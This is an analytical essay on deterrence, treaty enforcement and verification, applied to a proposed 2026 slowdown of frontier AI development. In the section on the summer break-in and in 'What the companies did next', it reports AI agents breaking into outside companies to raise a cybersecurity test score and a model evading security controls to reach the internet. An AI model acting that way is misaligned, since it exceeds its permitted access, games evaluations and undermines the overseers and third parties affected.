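Whether a state would carry out the threat depends on how likely sabotage is to work. Suppose the state sees a 30% chance that a rival's project will succeed and cause it 100 units of harm, which is an expected harm of 30 units. If sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping the project, it prevents 15 of those units, so the state would attack if it expected 10 units of harm from retaliation. If sabotage has only a 20% chance of working, it prevents 6 units, and the state would hold back. The rival can make the same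 calculation and would then go ahead with its project.

Critics doubt that sabotage would be reliable enough. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher and forecaster, pointed out in 2025 that AI progress is hard to observe, that a state can spread its computing across many sites, and that there is no clear threshold for when an attack would be justified. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, gives some support to these doubts. It damaged about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, but Iran replaced them and continued. Stopping an AI project for a year would help an attacker only if the attacker could use that time or strike again.

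*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, by the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr (2025), warns of escalation. An attack on a data centre is an attack on another country's territory, and a nuclear-armed country may respond with force. A state might also mistake a large commercial training run for a bid for dominance, much as Cold War radar operators mistook harmless signals for missiles. If each side expects strikes on its data centres, it may hide or harden them, which makes its intentions even harder to judge.

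Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that states already have the motive and some of the means to sabotage each other, whether or not anyone endorses sabotage. They propose stabilising the situation by agreeing on which projects would provoke a response, keeping data centres away from cities, and letting AI systems inspect projects without revealing the projects' secrets. They also oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI, because China would see it and might attack it. Their proposal is more convincing as a warning against such a project than as a way to keep the peace, since the threat of sabotage is safest when both sides can see that neither has a project to attack.

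## When agreements to limit shared dangers hold

No court can make a nuclear-armed state keep a treaty, so an agreement between such states lasts only while each expects to lose more than it would gain by breaking it. The simplest reason to expect a loss is that the two sides will have to deal with each other again.

Take the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 1 for restraining alone. Suppose two players repeat it with no fixed end. Each holds back until the other races, and from then on races in every round. A player that cheats gains 1 at once (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). If it gives the next round a weight of *w* compared with the present one, the round after that has a weight of *w*², and the later losses add up to

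*w* + *w*² + *w*³ + … = *w* / (1 − *w*)

Restraint pays as long as this sum is at least 1, which means *w* ≥ 1/2.

The weight *w* reflects both patience and the chance of another round. A player that values the next round at 90% of the present one, and thinks it 80% likely to happen, has a *w* of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The punishment does not have to last forever. A player using "tit for tat" starts with restraint and then copies its rival's last move, and with these payoffs the threshold is again one half. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tit for tat won both of political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, including the second, in which all 63 entrants knew the results of the first. But constant racing is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so patience makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

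In a real agreement, a round lasts as long as it takes to notice a violation and respond. At a discount rate of 10% a year, *w* falls below one half only if a round lasts more than seven years. Almost any two governments that expect to last could pass this test, so impatience alone cannot explain why so many agreements fail.

### When one round can be decisive

Repetition stops sustaining cooperation if the players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating after the last round, so both players race in it. They then have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. In practice, people rarely reason that far back. In long games with a known end, they behave much as they do in games without one, except in the final few rounds.

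In a race for a decisive advantage, a player may be able to bring about the last round by cheating. Suppose racing alone has a probability *q* of giving the racer a permanent lead, worth 4 in every later round, because the rival can no longer catch up or retaliate. Otherwise the rival starts racing too, and each later round is worth 2. The cheat can then expect 2 + 2*q* in each later round, so it loses only 1 − 2*q* per round compared with restraint. Restraint lasts if

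*w* ≥ 1 / (2 × (1 − *q*))

If *q* is 20%, the required weight rises from 0.5 to 0.63, and if *q* is 40%, it rises to 0.83. Once *q* reaches 50%, no weight is enough, because a player who cheats can expect to do no worse in later rounds. More patience doesn't help, since a patient player also values a permanent lead more.

Agreements can also be harder to sustain when they have many parties. Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that punishing a country that cheats usually hurts the countries that punish it, so they may prefer to forgive and renegotiate. A country thinking of cheating can foresee this. Two countries can still sustain full cooperation, but three or more may not be able to. When the gains from cooperation are large, deterring free riders takes severe penalties, which are less believable. This helps explain Barrett's 1994 result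 that treaties may attract very few members in such cases.

### Five ways to change the game

Verification exposes cheating sooner, which leaves a cheater less time to turn a secret advantage into a permanent lead. It also reduces mistrust by reassuring a state that would hold back if it were sure its rival was doing the same. But inspectors can only report violations, so an agreement also needs someone to respond to them.

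Trade penalties target countries that free ride by staying outside an agreement. Suppose a country that joins has a net loss of 3 units, and a country that stays out loses half a unit for each member that stops trading with it. If there are four members, a country loses only 2 units by staying out, so it doesn't join, but if there are eight, it would lose 4, so it does. The tipping point is six members, where the two losses are equal. Everyone joining and nobody joining are both equilibria, which is why Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that a link to trade creates a coordination game at best.

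Requiring a minimum number of countries to ratify a treaty before it takes effect removes the fear of going first. If neither of two rivals is bound until both have ratified, a state that ratifies alone can still race and gets a payoff of 2 instead of 1. In the trade example, a treaty that took effect with seven members would be past the tipping point from its first day. But any country whose ratification is essential can veto the treaty.

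Payments help when an agreement would leave some countries worse off. If it would leave a rich country 10 better off and a poor one 3 worse off, a payment of 5 from the rich country to the poor one makes both better off. Barrett argues that payments alone hardly increase the cooperation a treaty can sustain, because each rich country would like the others to pay.

Liability makes an actor pay for harm to outsiders. It works best inside a country, where courts can seize assets, though even there it works only within the limits that Shavell described. Liability between states is rare, and the sums are small. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

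### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. Every UN member eventually ratified the protocol. Developed countries had largely stopped producing CFCs by the mid-1990s, and the rest of the world followed by 2010.

Ozone depletion was unusually well suited to international agreement. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists a danger that people could easily understand (skin cancer), agreement among scientists, and reasonable substitutes for the chemicals responsible. For most countries the benefits of acting exceeded the costs, and some influential ones would have gained even by acting alone. American officials estimated in the 1980s that if only the United States phased out the chemicals, it would gain benefits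 of about $1.4 trillion at a cost of $21 billion.

The Montreal Protocol also had to stop production from moving abroad and bring in poorer countries. It banned members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that each new member shrank the market open to outsiders, until staying out made little sense. Barrett thinks the threat of a trade ban was believable because members worried about losing production to outsiders, so the ban also protected their own industries. From 1990, rich countries paid into a fund that covered developing countries' extra costs of complying.

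Two violations tested the treaty. In the mid-1990s Russia warned that it would miss its deadline. The other members hinted at trade restrictions and offered money, and Russia complied. Then in 2018 scientists analyzing air samples reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, which no government had disclosed. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

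### Kyoto, Paris and the climate club

*Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* explains that countries need reasons to make deep commitments when they join a climate treaty, to stay in it and to comply. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave them too little reason to do any of these. It set binding limits for industrial countries, averaging about 5% below their 1990 emissions, and none for China or India. A country that missed its limit had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty, but no country had to accept a limit for that period. The United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target.

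Barrett had warned in 1999 that Kyoto's negotiators were bargaining over targets when they should first have asked what they could enforce. Still, the economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that the treaty cut emissions inside the countries with limits by about 7%, though not the emissions caused by what those countries consumed, because they imported more.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Nearly every country joined, although the United States has since left twice, most recently in January 2026. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* describes the agreement as self-enforcing because it is voluntary, but adds that limiting climate change would take much larger cuts than countries pledged. Free riding therefore continued despite near-universal membership,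 because each member can promise too little.

William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" in 2015 to make stronger commitments last. Its members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all goods from non-members. In his model, only coalitions that do very little are stable without penalties, but a small tariff can sustain a large coalition that cuts emissions substantially.

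Suppose a country sells $200 billion of goods a year to club members, and joining would cost it $4 billion. If members put a 3% tariff on outsiders' goods, staying out would cost the country up to $6 billion, so it has reason to join. If members bought only $100 billion of its goods, the tariff would cost it at most $3 billion, and it would stay out. A club therefore needs some very large economies among its founders.

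A uniform tariff is easier to administer because customs officers don't have to work out the emissions behind each product, which Barrett considered virtually impossible. The main danger is that retaliation could lead to a trade war. The European Union has taken a narrower approach, and since January 2026 it has charged for the emissions from producing imported steel, cement and a few other materials.

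### Nuclear treaties went as far as states could check

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from far away. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow for telling small tests from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Both countries then tested underground for decades.

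A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions and has a worldwide network of sensors to detect them, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. Nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a nuclear explosion between 2000 and 2025. A treaty that is not in force can still influence states if each expects that its own test would lead others to test.

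The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep nuclear weapons. The other members agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the five to work towards disarmament. President Kennedy had warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries by the 1970s, but today there are only nine. Of those nine, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Inspectors missed a large secret programme in Iraq in the 1980s because they visited only the sites that Iraq had declared. The treaty is not the only reason the number of nuclear-armed countries is low, since American protection gave West Germany, Japan and others less reason to want a bomb.

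The first American–Soviet limits on missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites to check compliance. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles added inspectors, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. Inspectors stationed outside former production sites could weigh and scan departing vehicles without entering them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). This let each side check the other without learning how its missiles were built. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

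New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that each country could make 18 inspections a year at short notice. In ten of them, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host could cover as long as the number remained clear. If 10% of a country's missiles carried extra warheads, ten random checks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one. If 1% did, the chance would be only 10%. Such checks can easily miss the odd extra warhead, but they are good at catching cheating on a scale that matters militarily.

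Russia blocked inspections in August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and suspended the treaty six months later. CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* cites a State Department estimate that Russia nevertheless had not significantly exceeded its limits.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, and that the United States never formally answered. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then said that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did. This is close to the simplest form of the repeated game, but neither side can now count the warheads on the other's missiles. American officials want a new treaty to cover Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal,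 while China says it will not join disarmament talks at this stage.

On 19 November 2026 the three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this "woefully insufficient" and notes that the three, with Britain and France, have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

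In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) suggests a modest first step in which the presidents of the United States, Russia and China would each promise to keep to 700 deployed missiles and bombers as long as the other two did. The latest figures are 659 for the United States and 540 for Russia, both from 2022, and about 492 for China, so nobody would have to cut anything. Countries can count missiles and bombers by satellite, without the inspections that China has always refused. But the pledge would not limit warheads. A country with 400 single-warhead missiles that could each carry three would be free to add 800 warheads. Lewis presents the idea as a way to gain time for talks, and it seems well suited to that.

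### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing or possessing biological weapons but has no routine inspections. The United States had given up its programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people.

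In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. At a discount rate of 10%, a punishment 14 years away carries only about a quarter of the weight of an immediate one, well below the half that restraint requires.

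Inspections would have helped less with biological weapons than they did with missiles. The same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and its operators can clean it before inspectors arrive. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system after six years of talks, arguing that it would miss cheating and expose companies' secrets.

### Did the agreements change anything?

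| Agreement | Parties | Ease of checking | Gain from cheating | Cost of restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Nearly all countries | Good | Small | Low, with a fund for poorer countries | CFCs almost gone |
| Kyoto Protocol | Under 40 with limits | Good | Moderate | High for some | Small cuts, two major absences |
| Paris Agreement | Nearly all countries | Good | Little, as targets are voluntary | Chosen by each country | Pledges too weak |
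| 1963 test ban | 3, later over 100 | Good | Small | Low | Members complied, testing moved underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 190 | Fair | Large for a threatened state | Low for protected allies | Nine nuclear-armed states |
| New START | 2 | Good until 2022 | Small | Low | Limits roughly kept, no successor |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly 190 | Poor | Uncertain | Low for most | Massive Soviet cheating |

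In most of the agreements that held, the parties had little to gain from cheating and gave up little by restraining themselves. These two factors matter more than the number of parties, which explains little. The Montreal Protocol succeeded with nearly every country taking part, while the United States and Russia could not agree on a successor to New START.

That pattern fits the sceptical view of George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom. They argued in 1996 that states keep most of their agreements because those agreements require little more than the states would have done anyway. A high rate of compliance is therefore poor evidence that treaties work. The important measure is an agreement's depth, or how far it moves states from what they would otherwise have done, and deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

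Several of these cases support them. The 1963 ban left both superpowers free to keep testing nuclear weapons underground. The United States had good reason to give up CFCs without a treaty, and it had stopped making biological weapons three years before the 1972 treaty that banned them. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that early cuts in CFCs looked much like the cuts countries would have made voluntarily.

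Other evidence is hard to reconcile with this view. The Soviet Union would hardly have scrapped hundreds of fairly new missiles in the late 1980s without American cuts in return. Russia would have kept making CFCs for longer without pressure from the other members of the Montreal Protocol. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated in 2016 that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes a country less likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after accounting for uninterested countries being more likely to join. No statistical method can fully remove that bias, but their result and the missile cuts together are enough to reject the strongest version of the sceptics' claim. The sceptics seem right about the Paris Agreement, and about the danger of judging a treaty by how many countries obey it.

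### Would an AI agreement hold?

AI shares some features with the dangers that past agreements successfully limited. Only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable models, much as a few chemical companies made most CFCs. They rely on advanced chips from a handful of factories, so members of an agreement could refuse to sell chips to countries outside it, as members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade CFCs with nonmembers. Refusing to sell chips will have less effect as China makes better ones of its own. Companies could also keep selling their existing models during a limit on training new ones, so the limit would cost them less than a complete ban.

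In other ways AI is closer to biological weapons. The same data centre can serve customers or train a dangerous model, and a thief can copy a finished model in hours. Restraint is also expensive for companies that have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, and they have no substitute that would earn as much.

Large computing sites are easy to find. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips for three months. With cooling, the chips would draw well over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, and satellites could see the buildings and power lines. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would draw about as much as a large office building, but it would need 25 years to do the same work. Better methods, however, reduce the computing needed. If each year's requirement were a third of the previous year's, after four years the hidden site could train an equivalent model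 in less than four months.

Because small sites are hard to find, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards. It also discusses limiting the connections between groups of chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, but a small group can answer users' questions, so slow connections between groups would hinder training much more than ordinary service. Developers could partly get around these limits by spreading training across sites with methods that need less communication. Very capable AI might also help cheaters defeat the checks.

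Finding out what a known site is doing is harder than finding the site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a version of the monitoring used outside missile factories. Inspectors would measure a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic without going in. These measurements can suggest what the computers are doing but can't prove it. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model improves by practising tasks, so much of the computing looks like ordinary use. Inspectors would probably also need some access to records or to the chips.

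AI differs from most of the successes mainly in how much a cheater might gain. No country could have dominated the world by secretly making refrigerants, but a government might think a secret lead in AI would be permanent. Suppose each month of undetected racing has a 5% chance of producing such a lead, and governments discount the future at 10% a year. If the other side can detect cheating and respond within two months, *q* is about 10%, the required weight is 0.55 and the actual weight is 0.98, so restraint can last. If detection and response take a year, *q* is 46%, the required weight is 0.93 and the actual weight is 0.91, so each side does better by cheating. With these numbers, an agreement could survive a monitoring system that missed small violations, as New START did, but not one that took a year to catch large ones.

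## The attempt to slow frontier AI in 2026

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies agreed in public that AI development should slow down. By early December two of the companies had delayed large training runs, but no law or agreement limited how fast anyone could build more capable models.

### From the summer break-in to the White House accord

The alarm began in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. They did little damage, but Altman called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments.

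That month, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. It did not say when those tools should be used. Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague.

In early September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) recounts that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, said Coxon was right and put the chance of this above 10% within ten years.

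Amodei published his first essay on the morning of 12 September. Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed soon after noon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction of the plan that evening. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that the midterm elections were 51 days away and that members of Congress had begun to think that restricting AI would win votes.

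Amodei proposed slowing frontier AI without stopping training, and gave two reasons for acting now: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm like OpenAI's but more capable could do catastrophic damage. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of that time. He argued that even an extra year or two of safety work could now greatly reduce the risk.

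President Trump pushed back. He had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, and his administration did not want to lose the American lead over China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that refusing would show they were only trying to shape regulation in their own favour or influence the election.

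Trump then met President Xi Jinping in Washington. On 25 September the White House announced a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents, and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits that would continue in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China confirmed both the next day. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) adds that Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control.

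The channel could matter if runaway agents from an American company attacked Chinese computers and Chinese leaders had to judge quickly whether the attack was deliberate. But it does not slow development, just as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow did not limit missiles.

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

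- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

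### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan has three steps, and each is meant to remove a different obstacle to slowing down.

**Embedded evaluators** address the problem that outsiders cannot see what a company is doing. Each company would give an independent team offices, access badges and laptops. The team would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

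**Coordination among democracies** addresses the disadvantage of slowing down alone. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Martin wrote that the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. If that assurance would be enough for them to slow down, they are in a trust dilemma instead.

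**Global coordination** is meant to loosen the limit that China sets on the other two steps, since Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones. He ranks a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, as the easiest agreement to reach, followed by shared testing before release and then a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He argues that a country would give up little strategic advantage by moving from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares this to treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. But AI progress is much harder to check than missile numbers, which weakens the comparison.

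### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal in themselves, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing each one's harm to competition against its benefits.

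If five AI companies agreed not to train a more powerful model for six months, their customers might have to wait longer for a better product than they would under competition, and a court could see the agreement as a limit on output. A safety argument might not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against members competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected this defence because it assumed that competition itself is harmful.

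Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust cases may deter even useful cooperation, such as joint safety tests. An article in Lawfare calls a coordinated pause the sharpest form of the problem and quotes a leading company's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. A court might infer an agreement if rivals answer such a statement with statements of their own, though one company's statement alone is not an agreement.

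Congress could create an antitrust exemption for safety work, like the one that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Another Lawfare article suggests that regulators could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Such guidance would help with joint testing more than with a pause, because it does not bind the courts or stop customers from suing.

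*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Much of Amodei's plan can go ahead without one. A company can slow down on its own or admit evaluators, and rivals can lobby together for a law that would bind them all. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle mainly to a private agreement between companies to limit their speed, and a law setting the same limit would avoid the problem.

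### What the companies did next

In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security controls and accessed the internet without authorisation. It also postponed its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". But it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, and on the day of the White House accord it launched products meant to let AI act more independently.

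Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company will not begin pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after finishing a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

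*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The effect depends on how fast each model helps build the next. The table shows how many models a company could build in a year if it could start developing each one only once it was allowed to use the previous one.

| Time to develop each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
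|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

A fixed wait slows development by a larger percentage when development is faster, which is when slowing it is most useful. The 14-day wait reduces the number of models by 13% in the first row and 32% in the second. In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the older model during the wait.

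Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Such a limit could last longer than a delay, but it would require an agreed way to measure intelligence above the human level, which does not exist.

Other evidence suggests that Google has not slowed down. It released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, as the independent tester Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Companies finish most of a model's training well before release, so these releases don't prove that Hassabis was insincere. But Google has announced no comparable delay.

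On 5 November the independent evaluator METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR's researchers believed much of the speed-up came from using AI to help develop the models. Later that month Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each.

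### Restraint, self-interest or talk?

The delays are evidence of real restraint, since no law required them and both companies acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. They also partly answer Sacks's dare. But they are small. If a company has doubled its pace, stopping all work for six weeks would still leave it with about 77% more progress over a year than at the old pace. Anthropic's delay covers only pre-training, so it probably slows progress less than a full stop would.

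Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. This also suggests that the delay cost the company little, since investors did not seem to see it as a sacrifice. That makes the delay a weaker signal of good intentions.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his business. He points out that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and that his proposals would make rivals adopt practices Anthropic already has. He also doubts that embedded evaluators can work without government backing. Bank supervisors are effective because the state can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the person at the next desk may end up applying for a job at the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before the energy company collapsed in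 scandal.

METR's report on Anthropic is an early test of this criticism. Anthropic invited METR in, supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview staff. METR takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it free use of their models, and Anthropic could still withdraw METR's access. METR then published a finding that was awkward for a chief executive who was calling for a slowdown. This shows some independence, but not much, because rapid progress was also good news for potential investors in Anthropic. A finding that threatened a profitable release would be a better test.

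Amodei's second essay answers part of the charge of self-interest. He wants a law to require evaluators at every frontier company. He says federal rules should be a minimum, states should be free to go further in most areas, and obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation only to protect itself would ask for the opposite. Anthropic had also argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Such rules would still cost Anthropic less than they would cost a rival that had to build its safety systems from scratch.

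Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on state laws and liability, but objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful companies can make the risks very small. If even the best company's safety work is far from good enough, a race to copy it does not make up for that company helping to drive the race to superintelligence. Amodei replies to critics in general that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. He does not say what evidence would change his mind, which makes this promise hard to check.

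On the evidence so far, the companies have gone beyond talk, but their restraint has been limited and has required little sacrifice. It may still fail to slow frontier AI. METR's data ended in October, before Anthropic's delay, so they cannot be used to judge whether the delay had any effect, and there is no evidence yet that the frontier as a whole is advancing more slowly.

### The case against slowing down

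If AI would save lives, some people would die because of a delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 6 million deaths. A delay that cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million people now alive, on average. On these figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.075 percentage points. But if it doesn't lower the risk, perhaps because a less careful developer catches up, 6 million more people die with no gain in safety.

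The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic, accepts that restraint has such costs but argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably still use a good deal of it. He thinks the hard questions are whether particular kinds of restraint would work in practice. His strongest point is that the option to slow down is worth having even for people who don't yet want to use it.

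The most common objection to slowing down is competition from China, where Berkowitz observed that nobody was having a similar change of heart. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, and resume as slowly as it safely could if China insisted on racing. The pause would use up part of the lead, but it would also show whether Chinese leaders are open to a deal, which Truman never found out about Stalin.

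A slowdown could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Trent writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's plan "functions like a moat". Price cuts have cost Anthropic revenue, so it would benefit greatly from weaker competition. If audits cost $20 million a year, a start-up with $30 million in revenue could not afford them, but the expense would be minor for Anthropic. Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers. A speed limit on only the most advanced models would help smaller rivals catch up, whereas a private agreement among the leaders could preserve the current ranking.

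Slowing down might also hurt the wider economy. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of American output in 2027. That is a reason to slow down gradually and with warning, but it also means that a later slowdown would do more economic damage.

### Rules that would bind every company

The US government has already held back AI models. Over the summer, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. Fortune described these restrictions as having few rules and little transparency. Unpredictable orders give companies some reason to prefer a law.

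Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference | Incentive it would change |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | A company would gain less by rushing a dangerous model to market, because the government could block it |
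| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | A company could not beat careful rivals to market by skipping tests |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm, possible speed limits | Companies would bear more of the harm, and could slow down knowing that American rivals had to as well |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards Amodei's plan. Requiring approval before release would still let a company use an unreleased model to speed up its research. A speed limit could prevent this. Most of the act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would begin around the end of 2028. Liability would also be a limited deterrent to the worst disasters, as Shavell's argument implies.

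Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but any bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

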